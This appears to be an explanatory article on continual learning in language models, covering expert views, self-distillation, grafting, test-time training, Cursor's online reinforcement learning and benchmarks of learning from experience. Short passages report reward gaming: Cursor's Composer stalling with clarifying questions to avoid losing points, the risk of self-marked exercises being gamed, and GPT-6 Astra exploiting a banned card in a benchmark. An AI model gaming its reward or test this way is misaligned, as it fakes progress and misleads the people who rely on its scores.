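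Finding the training material may be harder. Longer inputs take more compute to process, so the same amount of compute covers fewer of them, as Patel suggested in the interview. To make good use of six months of experience, a model presumably also needs to train on many six-month stretches of work, with some indication of how well each one went. Each of those records takes six months to produce, and work of that kind is among the least grindable.

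Patel's other objection is that lasting knowledge needs compression. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens and has about 0.075 bits of weights for each one, roughly 35 million times less than its cache uses per token. People also forget most of what happens at work but keep the judgement they gained from it. He mentions rare people who can recall nonsense syllables years later but struggle with abstractions. These human examples are weak evidence about machines, which can keep both exact records and general lessons. *Prosaic Continual Learning* expresses fair confidence that context and stored memories can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, but its proposed method for training models to use them is an untested sketch.

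If a model improved steadily for six months inside one very long context window, it would be learning continually for as long as the window lasted. Reaching AGI this way would show that AGI doesn't require weight updates, though the model would still have relied on continual learning.

### What else might be missing

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that AGI may be closer than people expect if recent methods for updating weights scale up and no other major obstacle emerges. Several researchers think another major obstacle has already emerged.

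Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agrees with Patel that continual learning is important, but he thinks it is a more fundamental problem that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". In his interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he compares a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first. He also describes a coding model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when the user points out the second.

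If he is right, better retention alone would be disappointing. A model might retain every correction permanently and still apply each one too narrowly, like an editor who learns to cut one joke but leaves in similar ones.

Sutskever doesn't think evolution can fully explain the human advantage. It may have prepared people for seeing and moving, but mathematics and programming are too recent for that. People also learn those well, so he concludes that humans probably have a better general method of learning. He has ideas about how to reproduce that method but won't discuss them publicly. He also says neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would make the method harder to reproduce.

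He also questions the usual idea of AGI. "A human being is not an AGI", he said, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. He would build something more like a superintelligent 15-year-old, who knows rather little but can go and learn to be a programmer or a doctor. On this view, the goal itself requires continual learning. Patel's December essay similarly describes future agents that would each have a "cognitive core" (a phrase from Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder) plus the knowledge and skills for one job.

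Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks no agent can learn enough in advance. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes his "big world hypothesis", which is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it is always approximate and needs constant updating. Sutton also thinks language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, so presumably he wouldn't expect continual learning alone to turn one into AGI. He has a stake in the answer because he co-founded Oak Lab, a company that aims to build agents that learn from their own experience. His hypothesis is plausible, but an approximate picture is good enough for many jobs, and how much updating each job needs is still an open question.

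Patel doesn't expect continual learning to be the last obstacle either. He thinks that by 2030 AI companies will have made significant progress on it without automating all knowledge work, and that he will be saying AGI also needs "X, Y, and Z". His reason is that if someone had shown him Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. This is a good reason to distrust any claim that one ability is the last one missing, though it doesn't identify what else might be missing.

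### Adapting to a job and gaining new skills

Whether continual learning would be enough for AGI depends on how strong a form of it we mean. A system that met Patel's standard, learning any white-collar job the way a person does, could do nearly all knowledge work after some practice, so it would be AGI almost by definition.

Greenblatt estimates that the human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime. In mid-2025 he expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, enough for a single model to do more than 3,000 lifetimes of learning. He concludes that AI would become vastly superhuman almost immediately if it learned as efficiently as the best people and used about as much computation as a brain. If learning that efficiently took far more computation per example, this might not happen so fast.

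Weaker forms of continual learning might leave AI well short of AGI. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI progress online, explains why by comparing two stages of training. Pretraining gives a model general but shallow ability. Reinforcement learning gives it deep ability, enough to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but only in skills that developers picked beforehand and built tasks for. A system that adapts to a job could likewise learn it shallowly or deeply.

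In the biologist's laboratory, with shallow adaptation, the AI would remember which stain the staff use, who prepared each slide and which dots the staff had rejected. Nesov thinks this could make models considerably more valuable. With deep adaptation, the AI would detect that it kept misidentifying macrophages, collect old slides with confirmed answers, train on them until it improved, and keep the skill. In effect, it would be running RLVR on itself.

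Nesov thinks shallow continual learning wouldn't bring AGI by itself, because it only helps a model apply abilities it already has. Jobs require many skills that no developer thought to train, and someone at an AI company would still have to choose each one and build training tasks for it. A system that could do this for itself could keep adding skills without the company's help. He limits the claim to the next few years, since larger training runs might later make reinforcement learning more general in some other way.

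Someone objected to Nesov that continual learning should let agents work on much longer projects, a large gain in ability. He replied that an agent's deep skills would still be limited to those developers had trained. This is uncertain, because if Amodei is right that reinforcement learning generalises when the range of tasks is wide enough, models may gain many deep skills that developers didn't choose to train. Familiarity with the workplace could then be most of what they lack.

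In June 2025, Patel considered self-directed training, in which a model would take general feedback, write its own practice problems and train on them. He thought this sounded really hard. A year later he described a more ambitious version, in which the model rehearses in a simulation of its workplace, but he called it much more speculative than other methods. Marking the exercises may be the hardest part, because a system that sets and marks its own exercises could learn to game the scoring, as Cursor's Composer did, and nobody would be there to correct it.

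The model might not have to manage this alone. One reply to Patel's December essay describes a large group of AI agents, organised like a company, that would find out from customers which skills were lacking, build the training environments and update the model they all share. The group might need 1,000 times as much data as a person to learn something, but could still learn it faster because tens of thousands of copies would be collecting the data. That might work for recognising macrophages, but according to the same reply it wouldn't work for winning a war, because the group can't send 1,000 copies to fight in 1,000 different wars.

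## How experience can be written into a model's weights

Learning only in the context window takes a lot of memory, because the KV cache grows with every token. The figure of 320 kilobytes per token for Llama 3 70B follows from the model's design. It has 80 layers, and in each layer 8 separate units store two lists of 128 numbers for the token, at two bytes per number:

80 × 8 × 2 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or 320 KB

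This is about 2.6 million bits for one token. The 70 billion weights, at 16 bits each, take up 1.12 trillion bits, or about 0.075 bits for each of the 15 trillion training tokens. Dividing 2.6 million by 0.075 gives Patel's ratio of about 35 million.

A 40-hour week of hearing and reading would add about 35 gigabytes to one user's cache, while the weights stay the same size however much the model learns.

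The ratio doesn't mean that weights learn 35 million times better, because training text is very repetitive and a model can't recite most of it, while the cache keeps enough detail to quote a document exactly. Context also has a large advantage because a model can pick up a lesson from one or two examples in it, while ordinary training needs far more. The methods below try to get lessons into the weights without losing too much of that advantage.

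### On-policy self-distillation

Suppose a model has spent a week preparing invoices for a firm that writes the day before the month. The staff corrected its dates on Monday. It gets them right while those corrections are in its context window, but goes back to putting the month first without them.

On-policy self-distillation trains a model to act without its accumulated context as it would with it. The same model serves as both teacher and student, but only the teacher is given the context.

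1. The student receives a task, such as a new invoice, and writes an attempt.
2. The teacher receives the task, the context and the student's attempt. It writes no answer of its own, as *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (2026) explains. It only works out, at each position in the attempt, how likely each possible next token is.
3. The training procedure compares the teacher's probabilities with the student's, token by token, and shifts the student's weights to bring the two closer.
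4. After many such tasks, the developer can delete the context.

"On-policy" means that the learner trains on its own attempts, so it gets corrections for the mistakes it makes. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several forms the context can take: worked solutions, demonstrations, feedback that arrives after the attempt, and reusable instructions.

Let P(yₜ) be the probability that the student gives to token t of its attempt, given the task and the tokens so far. Let Q(yₜ) be the probability that the teacher gives to the same token, given all of that plus the context. The loss is

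loss = average over the student's attempts of Σₜ log [ P(yₜ) / Q(yₜ) ]

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Developers can compare the two models' probabilities for every possible token at each position, not just the one the student chose.

For the first token of the date on an invoice for 4 October, the student gives 80% to "10" and 20% to "04", while the teacher, which has the corrections in its context, gives 10% and 90%. The loss at this position is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36. In the rest of the invoice, the corrections make little difference to the teacher's predictions, so the loss is close to zero and most of the training signal comes from the date.

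*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward of log Q(yₜ) − log P(yₜ) for each token. The reward is positive when knowing the context makes the token more likely. Nobody has to write the reward, because it comes from the difference between the two roles.

The formula, known as reverse KL, weights each token by the student's probability. Forward KL weights it by the teacher's probability, so it pushes the student harder toward right answers that the student would rarely give. Shenfeld and colleagues derived their method from reverse KL but found that forward KL worked best.

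### Transcripts and single rewards

The crudest alternative is to train the model to predict every token in the record of its week. Patel objects that nobody gets better at a job by memorising a transcript of each day. People keep a few useful lessons. A transcript also contains failed commands, small talk and the model's own mistakes, and plain imitation gives these the same weight as Monday's correction.

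Reinforcement learning with a single reward at the end doesn't show the model which token caused a failure. If a program marks a 2,000-token attempt wrong, the model gets one number for the whole attempt. Self-distillation makes 2,000 comparisons on the same attempt, one for each token, and also works without an automatic check.

But self-distillation can transfer to the weights only what the teacher has already learned in its context window. If the teacher learned the wrong lesson from the week, the method writes that lesson into the weights.

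Early mistakes by the student are another difficulty. The rest of the attempt builds on an error the teacher would not have made, so the teacher's probabilities for the later tokens are less useful. Patel mentions a possible fix called Trajectory-Refined Distillation, in which the teacher rewrites the attempt from the error onwards.

### Three skills, one model

Shenfeld and colleagues tested self-distillation on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available model with about 7 billion weights. They taught it to answer chemistry questions, choose the right call to a software tool, and answer medical questions. For each training question, the teacher saw an expert's answer. The researchers compared the result with ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers, and checked for forgetting with six older benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning, programming and following instructions. The model averaged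 65.5% on these benchmarks before this training.

| Skill | New skill before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After self-distillation | Older benchmarks after ordinary fine-tuning | Older benchmarks after self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1% | 66.2% | 70.2% | 53.4% | 64.5% |
| Tool use | 42.9% | 63.2% | 70.6% | 56.0% | 65.4% |
| Medical questions | 30.1% | 35.5% | 40.2% | 60.2% | 65.4% |

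Self-distillation taught each skill better than ordinary fine-tuning and caused much less forgetting, though some losses don't show in the averages. After the chemistry training, the model's score for following instructions fell from 74.3% to 66.8% (ordinary fine-tuning cut it to 35.3%). A single model trained with self-distillation on the three skills in turn kept each earlier skill while it learned the next.

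They also taught the model about natural disasters of 2025, which were too recent for its original training. When trained to predict the text of Wikipedia articles about the disasters, the model answered 9% of questions fully correctly, which supports Patel's complaint about transcripts. Fine-tuning on questions and answers raised the score to 80%, and self-distillation raised it to 89%. A system that always looked up the right article scored 91%, so storing plain facts in the weights was no more accurate than keeping them in notes.

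The method required about 2.5 times the computation of ordinary fine-tuning and four times the training time. It also depends on how well a model learns in context. It did worse than ordinary fine-tuning at 3 billion weights, but 4 points better at 7 billion and 7 points better at 14 billion. If this trend continues, frontier models should benefit more than the small ones tested, though three sizes from one model family are not much to extrapolate from.

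The bigger reservation is that the teacher relied on worked answers. It got every question right in the tool-use task, but it had the expert's answer. In the disaster task, when the teacher had only the article, the student's score dropped from 89% to 75%. A model learning on the job would rarely have worked answers. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from noisy demonstrations and user conversations to future work.

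In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026), a model attempted six tasks from the TaleSuite benchmark, four times each. The training procedure then distilled that experience into the weights, cleared the context and repeated the cycle. After five rounds, or 20 attempts per task, the average score had risen from 7.1 to 47.0. Twenty attempts is close to the amount of practice a person might get. The model was scored on the same tasks it had practised, so the result doesn't show whether the lessons would help with a new one.

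*Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) describes a method for learning from ordinary conversation. The teacher receives the user's next message, which often reveals what was wrong with the answer. If the user replies "shorter, please", the teacher can use that reply to rescore the long answer, and the student learns to be brief without being asked. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) describes a related method that extracts general lessons from a deployed model's interactions, distils them into its weights, and repeats the process with the updated model.

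### When the lessons keep coming

An employee learns hundreds of things in a year, so a method has to keep working for more than three rounds of training. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, in that order. They compared SDPO, a form of self-distillation in which the teacher sees feedback on the student's attempts, with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that rewards whole answers.

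SDPO was much better at first, raising the mathematics score from 32.7% to 56.4%, against 44.7% for GRPO. By the end of the sequence, the mathematics score had fallen back to 34.4%, and tool use was at 9.9%, far below the 48.9% the model had scored before any of this training. In another version, in which the teacher's weights followed the student's more quickly, the model's scores fell to near zero after the third subject and stayed there. The model trained with GRPO learned more slowly but finished above the original model in every category.

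Wang and colleagues think the dense feedback that makes self-distillation fast also makes it fragile. If the teacher has a flaw, such as an odd way of formatting answers, its feedback can reinforce that flaw at every token. The student picks it up, and because the teacher is built from the student, the flaw may be stronger in the next teacher. The researchers got better results in mathematics training by updating the teacher only once every ten steps.

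The damage also depended on how similar the tasks were. Training on one task improved performance on very similar tasks, and mostly left performance on very different ones unchanged or slightly better. The worst losses were on tasks similar enough to be affected but too different to benefit. That could be a problem for learning on the job, because much of what an employee learns at one firm is a slight variation on what other firms do.

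It's hard to say why the two experiments' results differ so sharply. They used different subjects, and Shenfeld's teacher was given expert answers while SDPO's was given feedback. Expert answers may make the teacher steadier. Either way, training a model on its own attempts doesn't by itself prevent forgetting.

### Changing only part of the model

Another approach is to limit which weights can change. An early version for neural networks was elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. It estimates how much each weight matters to old tasks and slows changes to the important ones.

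LoRA, the method that start-ups use to train add-ons for individual firms, leaves the original weights unchanged. A typical table of weights in Llama 3 70B has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million numbers. LoRA adds the product of two smaller tables, one with 8,192 rows and, say, 16 columns, the other with 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Together they have about 262,000 numbers, 0.4% as many as the original table. According to Transformer, an add-on takes about as much memory as a short iPhone video. A provider could keep one for each customer, which would not be feasible with a cache that grows by 35 gigabytes a week.

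An add-on's small size also limits what it can learn. Research from 2024 found that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning but also learns less. LoRA is probably adequate for learning a house style or a firm's filing system, but less so for a new profession.

Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan (2026), in *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning*, argue that developers have been too quick to give up on ordinary fine-tuning. They think it learns useful things and then applies them too roughly. Their method, grafting, trains an earlier version of the model, called the donor, on the new material. It then adds a scaled-down copy of the resulting change to the finished model:

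new weights = finished weights + λ × (donor after training − donor before training)

where λ is between 0 and 1. The reason for using a donor is that later training changes how a model interprets unfamiliar material. A model heavily trained on mathematics may treat a new task partly as mathematics, so learning the task alters the weights that mathematics depends on. In their simplified model with two tasks, if a fraction ε of the new material goes through the part that handles the old task, that part receives ε/(1 − ε) times as large an update as the other. With ε at 0.3 this is about 43%, and with ε at 0.05 it is about 5%.

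Grafting can also block changes to the most sensitive weights. If Δⱼ is the proposed change to weight j, and Fⱼ measures how strongly the model's old answers depend on that weight, then

disturbance to old answers ≈ ½ Σⱼ Fⱼ Δⱼ²

The method cancels at most 1% of the changes, those with the largest terms in this sum. That can be enough because the most sensitive 1% of weights accounted for nearly 75% of the disturbance.

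To test this, Wu and colleagues invented 200 people, places and other entities and taught 1,125 facts about them to a model with 1.7 billion weights. With one version of the blocking step, the model answered 99.5% of reworded questions correctly and did at least as well at mathematics as before. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the facts equally well but caused forgetting, while self-distillation caused almost no forgetting but taught fewer facts. On hard mathematics problems, grafting beat self-distillation in both this model and one with 8 billion weights, and it trained about ten times faster because the model didn't have to write new attempts.

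This matters for learning on the job because much experience comes from other people, such as a colleague's finished report or a client's late complaint. Grafting lets a model learn directly from such records, but it works best with a donor from before the end of pretraining, which often isn't publicly available. The main experiments also add only one body of material at a time, so they don't test grafting on the long sequence in which SDPO failed.

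Even smaller changes can have large effects. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a November 2026 experiment in which GPT-6 Astra directly edited 0.016% of a small model's weights. The small model's score on a 500-problem mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Such a large gain from so few edits may mean that the small model already had most of the ability but wasn't using it.

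In a preprint from the same month, a model with 27 billion weights edited its own weights after seeing graded answers to practice problems. Its best edit raised its score on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate, and three smaller models either made no edit or made edits that broke them. Nobody had independently repeated the result by late November. Neither test involved learning from use, but both suggest that storing a lesson may not take many weights.

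### Models that change while they read

The methods so far collect experience first and train on it later. Test-time training instead changes part of the model as it reads. That part has its own weights, W, and each new piece of text xₜ triggers a small training step:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η × (gradient of the error on xₜ)

The gradient shows how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, and η sets the size of the step. Since W has a fixed size, memory doesn't grow with the length of the text. But new material can overwrite old material in W, so forgetting can now happen in the middle of a document.

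Titans, which Google researchers published in December 2024, applies this idea to a small memory module beside a larger frozen model. As Transformer describes it, the module changes its weights when it encounters something surprising. Titans measures surprise by the gradient of the module's error, so text the module predicts poorly changes the weights much more than text it predicts well. This is a sensible way to use limited memory, but surprise isn't the same as importance. A random booking reference is very surprising but usually not worth remembering, while a client's third complaint about the same problem may be quite predictable and still matter a great deal.

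Nested Learning, which Google presented in November 2025, extends the idea to several speeds. Some parts of the model change quickly to handle the immediate context, others change slowly and store more stable patterns, and the deepest parts stay mostly fixed. Google built a prototype called Hope on top of Titans. IBM reports that Hope predicted text better than a standard model and did well at finding details in long documents. Gabe Goodhart, an IBM engineer, said in the same article that the work didn't solve forgetting, though spreading updates over several speeds could reduce it.

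Those tests measured language modelling and recall, such as finding a sentence in a long document, not improvement at a job over six months. To carry lessons into the next session, a provider would also have to save the changed weights for each user. The slower-updating parts of a design like Hope seem the natural place for lasting lessons, but somebody still has to decide which lessons to store there.

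### Online learning at Cursor

Cursor Tab suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses a key to accept it. By September 2025 it handled more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor was using people's responses to retrain it. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

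0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore does best if it makes a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%. The training method needs responses to the current version, so Cursor has to release each update before it can calculate the next. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% larger share of them. If programmers gave it the same number of opportunities, the total number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion, which is valuable in a tool that interrupts people all day but is a narrow skill.

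Cursor later applied the same approach to its coding agent, Composer, which does longer tasks. In a comparison reported in March 2026, Jackson and colleagues found that 2.28% more of its edits stayed in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. They describe the feedback as noisy and say progress requires large batches of it. They also found that Composer had learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. They changed the reward to stop this.

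When all users share one objective, their feedback can be pooled, which makes the noise in it manageable. Suppose Cursor wants to know whether a change raises the acceptance rate from 30% to 31%. By the usual statistical standards, it needs about 33,000 responses to each version, or 66,000 in all. Cursor Tab handles that many requests in about 15 seconds, although not every request leads to a suggestion. A firm that gives its AI 100 clear verdicts a week would need almost 13 years to collect that many.

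Large differences are much easier to detect. About 40 responses to each version would be enough to detect a rise from 30% to 60%, and the firm could collect those in a week. But it has many lessons to teach, and some may come up only twice a year. Pooling feedback with other firms doesn't help with lessons the firms disagree on. If half of them put the day first in dates and half put the month first, a shared model that can't tell the firms apart will be wrong about half the time.

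Patel says that every online learning system successfully released so far has had to learn the same thing from a very large number of users. Trajectory, a start-up that retrains open models on customers' feedback, is trying this at a smaller scale. Each customer gets its own model, but a company with many lawyers doing similar work, such as Harvey, can still combine their feedback. Inc. Russia reports that Harvey and Rogo use Trajectory to teach models the finer points of contract analysis and company valuation. Wu and colleagues cite Trajectory as an example of self-distillation scaled up in practice. Having these customers doesn't show whether the approach would work for a team of five, which is harder to establish.

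### Dreaming

In Patel's more speculative idea, which he calls "dreaming", a model makes up for scarce experience by rehearsing in simulations it builds itself. After a week with a client, the model would write practice tasks resembling that client's work, attempt them thousands of times, and update its weights in favour of whatever succeeded. Dreaming would use far more computation than writing a summary, but it wouldn't need any more of the client's time.

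His precedent is EfficientZero, a game-playing program. He says it would probably beat a first-time player if each had two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game. For every step in the real game, the program plays dozens of simulated games. Whether it is more sample-efficient than the person depends on whether those simulated games count as experience.

Unlike an Atari game, a client has no fixed rules or score. Cursor's experience suggests that the client would be the hard part to simulate. Jackson and colleagues say it is much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer, and they train on real users partly to avoid the errors that simulating them would introduce. A dreaming model would have to simulate its client from perhaps a week of conversation. If it wrongly concluded that the client liked long reports, it would practise writing them, and more practice would strengthen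 the habit.

Parts of the idea already work when answers are easy to check. In one experiment by Wu and colleagues, a model made up to 32 attempts at each hard mathematics problem in a set and kept one correct solution for each problem it solved. Training the model on these solutions with grafting improved its results on similar problems and on older benchmarks. But people had supplied the problems and the correct answers, and a dreaming model would have to produce both.

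## How much present systems improve with experience

Most deployed systems can learn on the job only through the context window or stored notes. In 2026, several research groups tried to measure how much these systems learn that way.

Ordinary benchmarks can't measure how much a model improves with experience, because they give it each problem in a fresh session, with no earlier problems to learn from. A high score shows only that the model was already capable. Even if the model keeps its memory between problems, its average score doesn't separate learning from existing ability. Suppose one system averages 80% over a sequence of problems and another averages 60%. If the first would also have scored 80% with its memory wiped before every problem, and the second only 40%, then only the second has learned anything. Rising scores are ambiguous too, because the later problems may be easier.

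The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 tasks from 89 professional roles, and each task consists of five linked assignments. The best of 17 systems, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments. Allowing one revision after feedback on a failed attempt raised the pass rate by a median of 5.3 percentage points. But the agents kept their memory both with and without the revision, so we can't tell how much earlier assignments helped with later ones.

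### The gain metric

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, deal with this by running each system on the same problems with and without its earlier experience. The gain on a problem is the difference between the two scores. To compare tasks with different scales, they divide the average gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (average with experience − average without) ÷ (highest possible average − average without)

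The benchmark has six tasks, each a sequence of related problems. The problems in a sequence share a hidden structure that a model couldn't have known from training but could work out as it went along.

| Task | Problems | What a learner can discover | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in two software projects | 19 | Where the main code is and how to run the tests | Fixing each bug in few steps |
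| Mapping radio channels | 90 | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones | Reporting the occupied channels accurately |
| Estimating survival in a fictional disease | 20 | Which factors matter across differently designed studies | Beating a forecast based on the current study's average |
| Answering questions about a database | 40 | How the tables are organised | Answering correctly after few queries |
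| Playing poker | 120 | The fixed habits of three types of opponent | Profit per hand |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | Growth rates for different products and cities | Forecasts close to actual sales |

Two or three specialists reviewed each task to check that it was realistic and that experience should help. Some sequences change partway through, so a system has to detect that part of what it learned is out of date.

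### Forty questions about a database

The database contains Amazon product reviews, and Asawa and colleagues deliberately made it awkward. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for other products, and the price column is called "prc". A system can run up to 15 exploratory queries before answering a question. A correct answer after *q* queries scores 1 − *q*/15, and a wrong answer scores zero.

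One question asks for the number of verified electronics purchases. A system that remembers the right table and column needs one query and scores 0.93. Without that knowledge, it would need two or three queries and score 0.87 or 0.80. After question 20, the database changes. For example, a new column holds updated electronics prices, but the old column remains, so a system that relies on its earlier notes would use the old prices.

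Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 scored a total of 22.05 with experience and 8.20 without, out of a possible 40. Its normalised gain was therefore

(22.05 − 8.20) ÷ (40 − 8.20) = 43.6%

That is an average improvement of 0.35 per question, equivalent to saving about five queries. Saving one or two queries per question can't explain a gain that large, so much of it probably came from questions the system would otherwise have got wrong.

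The maximum of 40 is also unrealistic, since it requires answering even the first question without looking at the database. A system that answered every question correctly after one query would have a gain of about 92%.

### Plain context and memory systems

Asawa and colleagues tested 12 combinations of a model and a memory method. Plain context keeps the whole history in the context window for as long as it fits. With a notepad, the model maintains its own notes. Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, while ACE updates a playbook after every problem. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, compresses long conversations, as Claude Code does.

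| Method | Model | Normalised gain | Score relative to GPT-5.4 without experience | Cost of one run through all six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 22.3% | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 19.0% | $39 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 15.1% | $18 |
| Plain context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18 |
| Plain context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | 10.2% | $50 |
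| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 3.5% | $32 |
| Plain context | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | 8.0% | $8 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 6.6% | $27 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% | −0.2% | $13 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 4.6% | $63 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 8.0% | $14 |
| Plain context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | −5.6% | $15 |

The benchmark paper concludes that plain context beats dedicated memory systems. This is convincing for ACE, which cost more than three times as much as plain context with the same model and gained less than half as much. It is much less convincing for Mem0, whose gain was about the same as that of plain context with GPT-5.4. Mem0 is ahead by 22.4% to 18.9% on the benchmark's online leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, though the averages there differ somewhat from the paper's.

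Memory can also make a model perform much worse. In the poker task, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad won 115 big blinds (the larger of the game's two forced bets) over 120 hands. Without any memory of earlier hands, it would have won 317.

A system can also have a high gain and still perform poorly. In the survival task, the same notepad system had the lowest score of the 12 but the highest gain, because it did so badly without experience. Judging whether a system would be useful to an employer requires both its gain and its score.

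Other experiments support a modest version of the finding. *SCLATE* (2026) followed agents through 30 simulated workdays and found that all ten models did better with every memory set-up tested than with no memory. But adding a separate memory system to an agent's built-in one made the results worse in 11 of 50 comparisons. One reason may be that repeatedly rewriting notes makes them less useful. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), memories that a model revised as experience arrived scored 17 to 38 points lower than memories it wrote from the whole batch at once.

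Plain context may succeed partly because the tasks are short. Over a few dozen problems, a system can keep most of the original record, but over six months of work it would have to compress or discard much of it.

### Two ways of failing

Some agents overreacted to the latest result. In the furniture task, one decided it had forecast too many sales of king-size beds in New York, so it predicted flat sales of about 230 a year. After the next round, it decided it had forecast too few and predicted growth of roughly 16% a year, reaching 580 beds by 2040. Its overall scores for those two rounds were 0.945 and 0.936, which gave it little reason to change its forecast twice.

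Others failed to use what they had already seen. The fifteenth clinical study lacked the variables that defined 28 of the 36 patient groups. Earlier studies contained relevant evidence, but the agent decided these groups belonged to "a different study schema" and gave all 28 the same survival estimates, earning almost nothing for that study. Agents working on the database also tended to stick to early mistakes even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

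Asawa and colleagues split the gain into two parts to separate these issues. Stability is the gain on the first problem after the task changes, when only older experience can help. Plasticity is the gain on the problems that follow, when the system can also learn from the new situation. Plain context and Claude Code did best on plasticity, and Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad did best on stability. GPT-5.4 showed almost no stability with either plain context or ACE, so most of what it learned seems to have been useful only until the task changed.

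### When earlier work is worth remembering

How much a system appears to learn also depends on how closely its tasks are related. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compares task sequences built so that later tasks can reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones with ordinary sequences without deliberate overlap. The tasks cover programming, research and reasoning about language.

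Tests of continual learning in AI agents measure plasticity, stability and generalisation. Plasticity is how much the agent improves as it first works through a sequence of tasks. Stability is whether its experience remains useful afterwards, and generalisation is whether that experience helps with tasks outside the sequence. The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes testing plasticity on a first pass, stability with the memory frozen, and generalisation on unseen tasks.

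Differences in plasticity between memory designs were clear on the controlled sequences but mostly not on the ordinary ones. On ordinary sequences and unseen tasks, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made the agent worse. To diagnose these problems, Shu and colleagues built MemProbe, a memory method that filters out unreliable experiences before storing lessons.

This makes it hard to predict from a benchmark score what an employer would get. An accountant who closes the books every month can reuse most of last month's procedure, while a consultant may carry little except judgement from one project to the next. The accountant's job looks like one of the controlled sequences, so present systems should do better at it than at the consultant's.

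### Replaying a board game

Epoch AI tests learning with Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game that models are unlikely to have memorised. An agent plays the five-day opening of the game's campaign ten times. It can take notes throughout and is told that only the last two attempts count. There are 21 objectives, and each attempt takes an experienced person two to four hours.

The first results, published in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), showed almost no learning. Over 30 attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed far below an expert's score of 20 objectives. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did better than GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, their predecessors from a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

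The agents were bad at managing fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 points of fatigue a round, compared with 3.5 with random play. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1, so their days lasted about half as many rounds as an expert's. They also kept choosing similar decks, even though the strongest deck might score twice as much as the weakest. Giving them an experienced player's advice added only 2 to 3.5 objectives.

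Epoch AI later introduced a learning score that works much like gain:

learning score = best of the last two attempts in a ten-attempt run − best of two attempts in a run that has only two

These scores were zero or negative at the time of an outside audit in late July. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that by October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from the extra practice in one experimental setting, and other frontier models had gained two or three. Epoch AI says more capable models now take better notes.

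This is the clearest sign of improvement in any of these tests, and the gain of two or three objectives is about as large as the one July's models got from expert advice. But the game and the instructions both changed over the summer. Epoch AI made it clearer to agents that they had to discover the objectives themselves, and in September it banned a powerful card. Epoch AI reports that GPT-6 Astra had exploited that card to reach a perfect score on more than half its attempts. A good employee would arguably find such a shortcut, and the best human player used the same card, but the benchmark was meant to measure broader learning.

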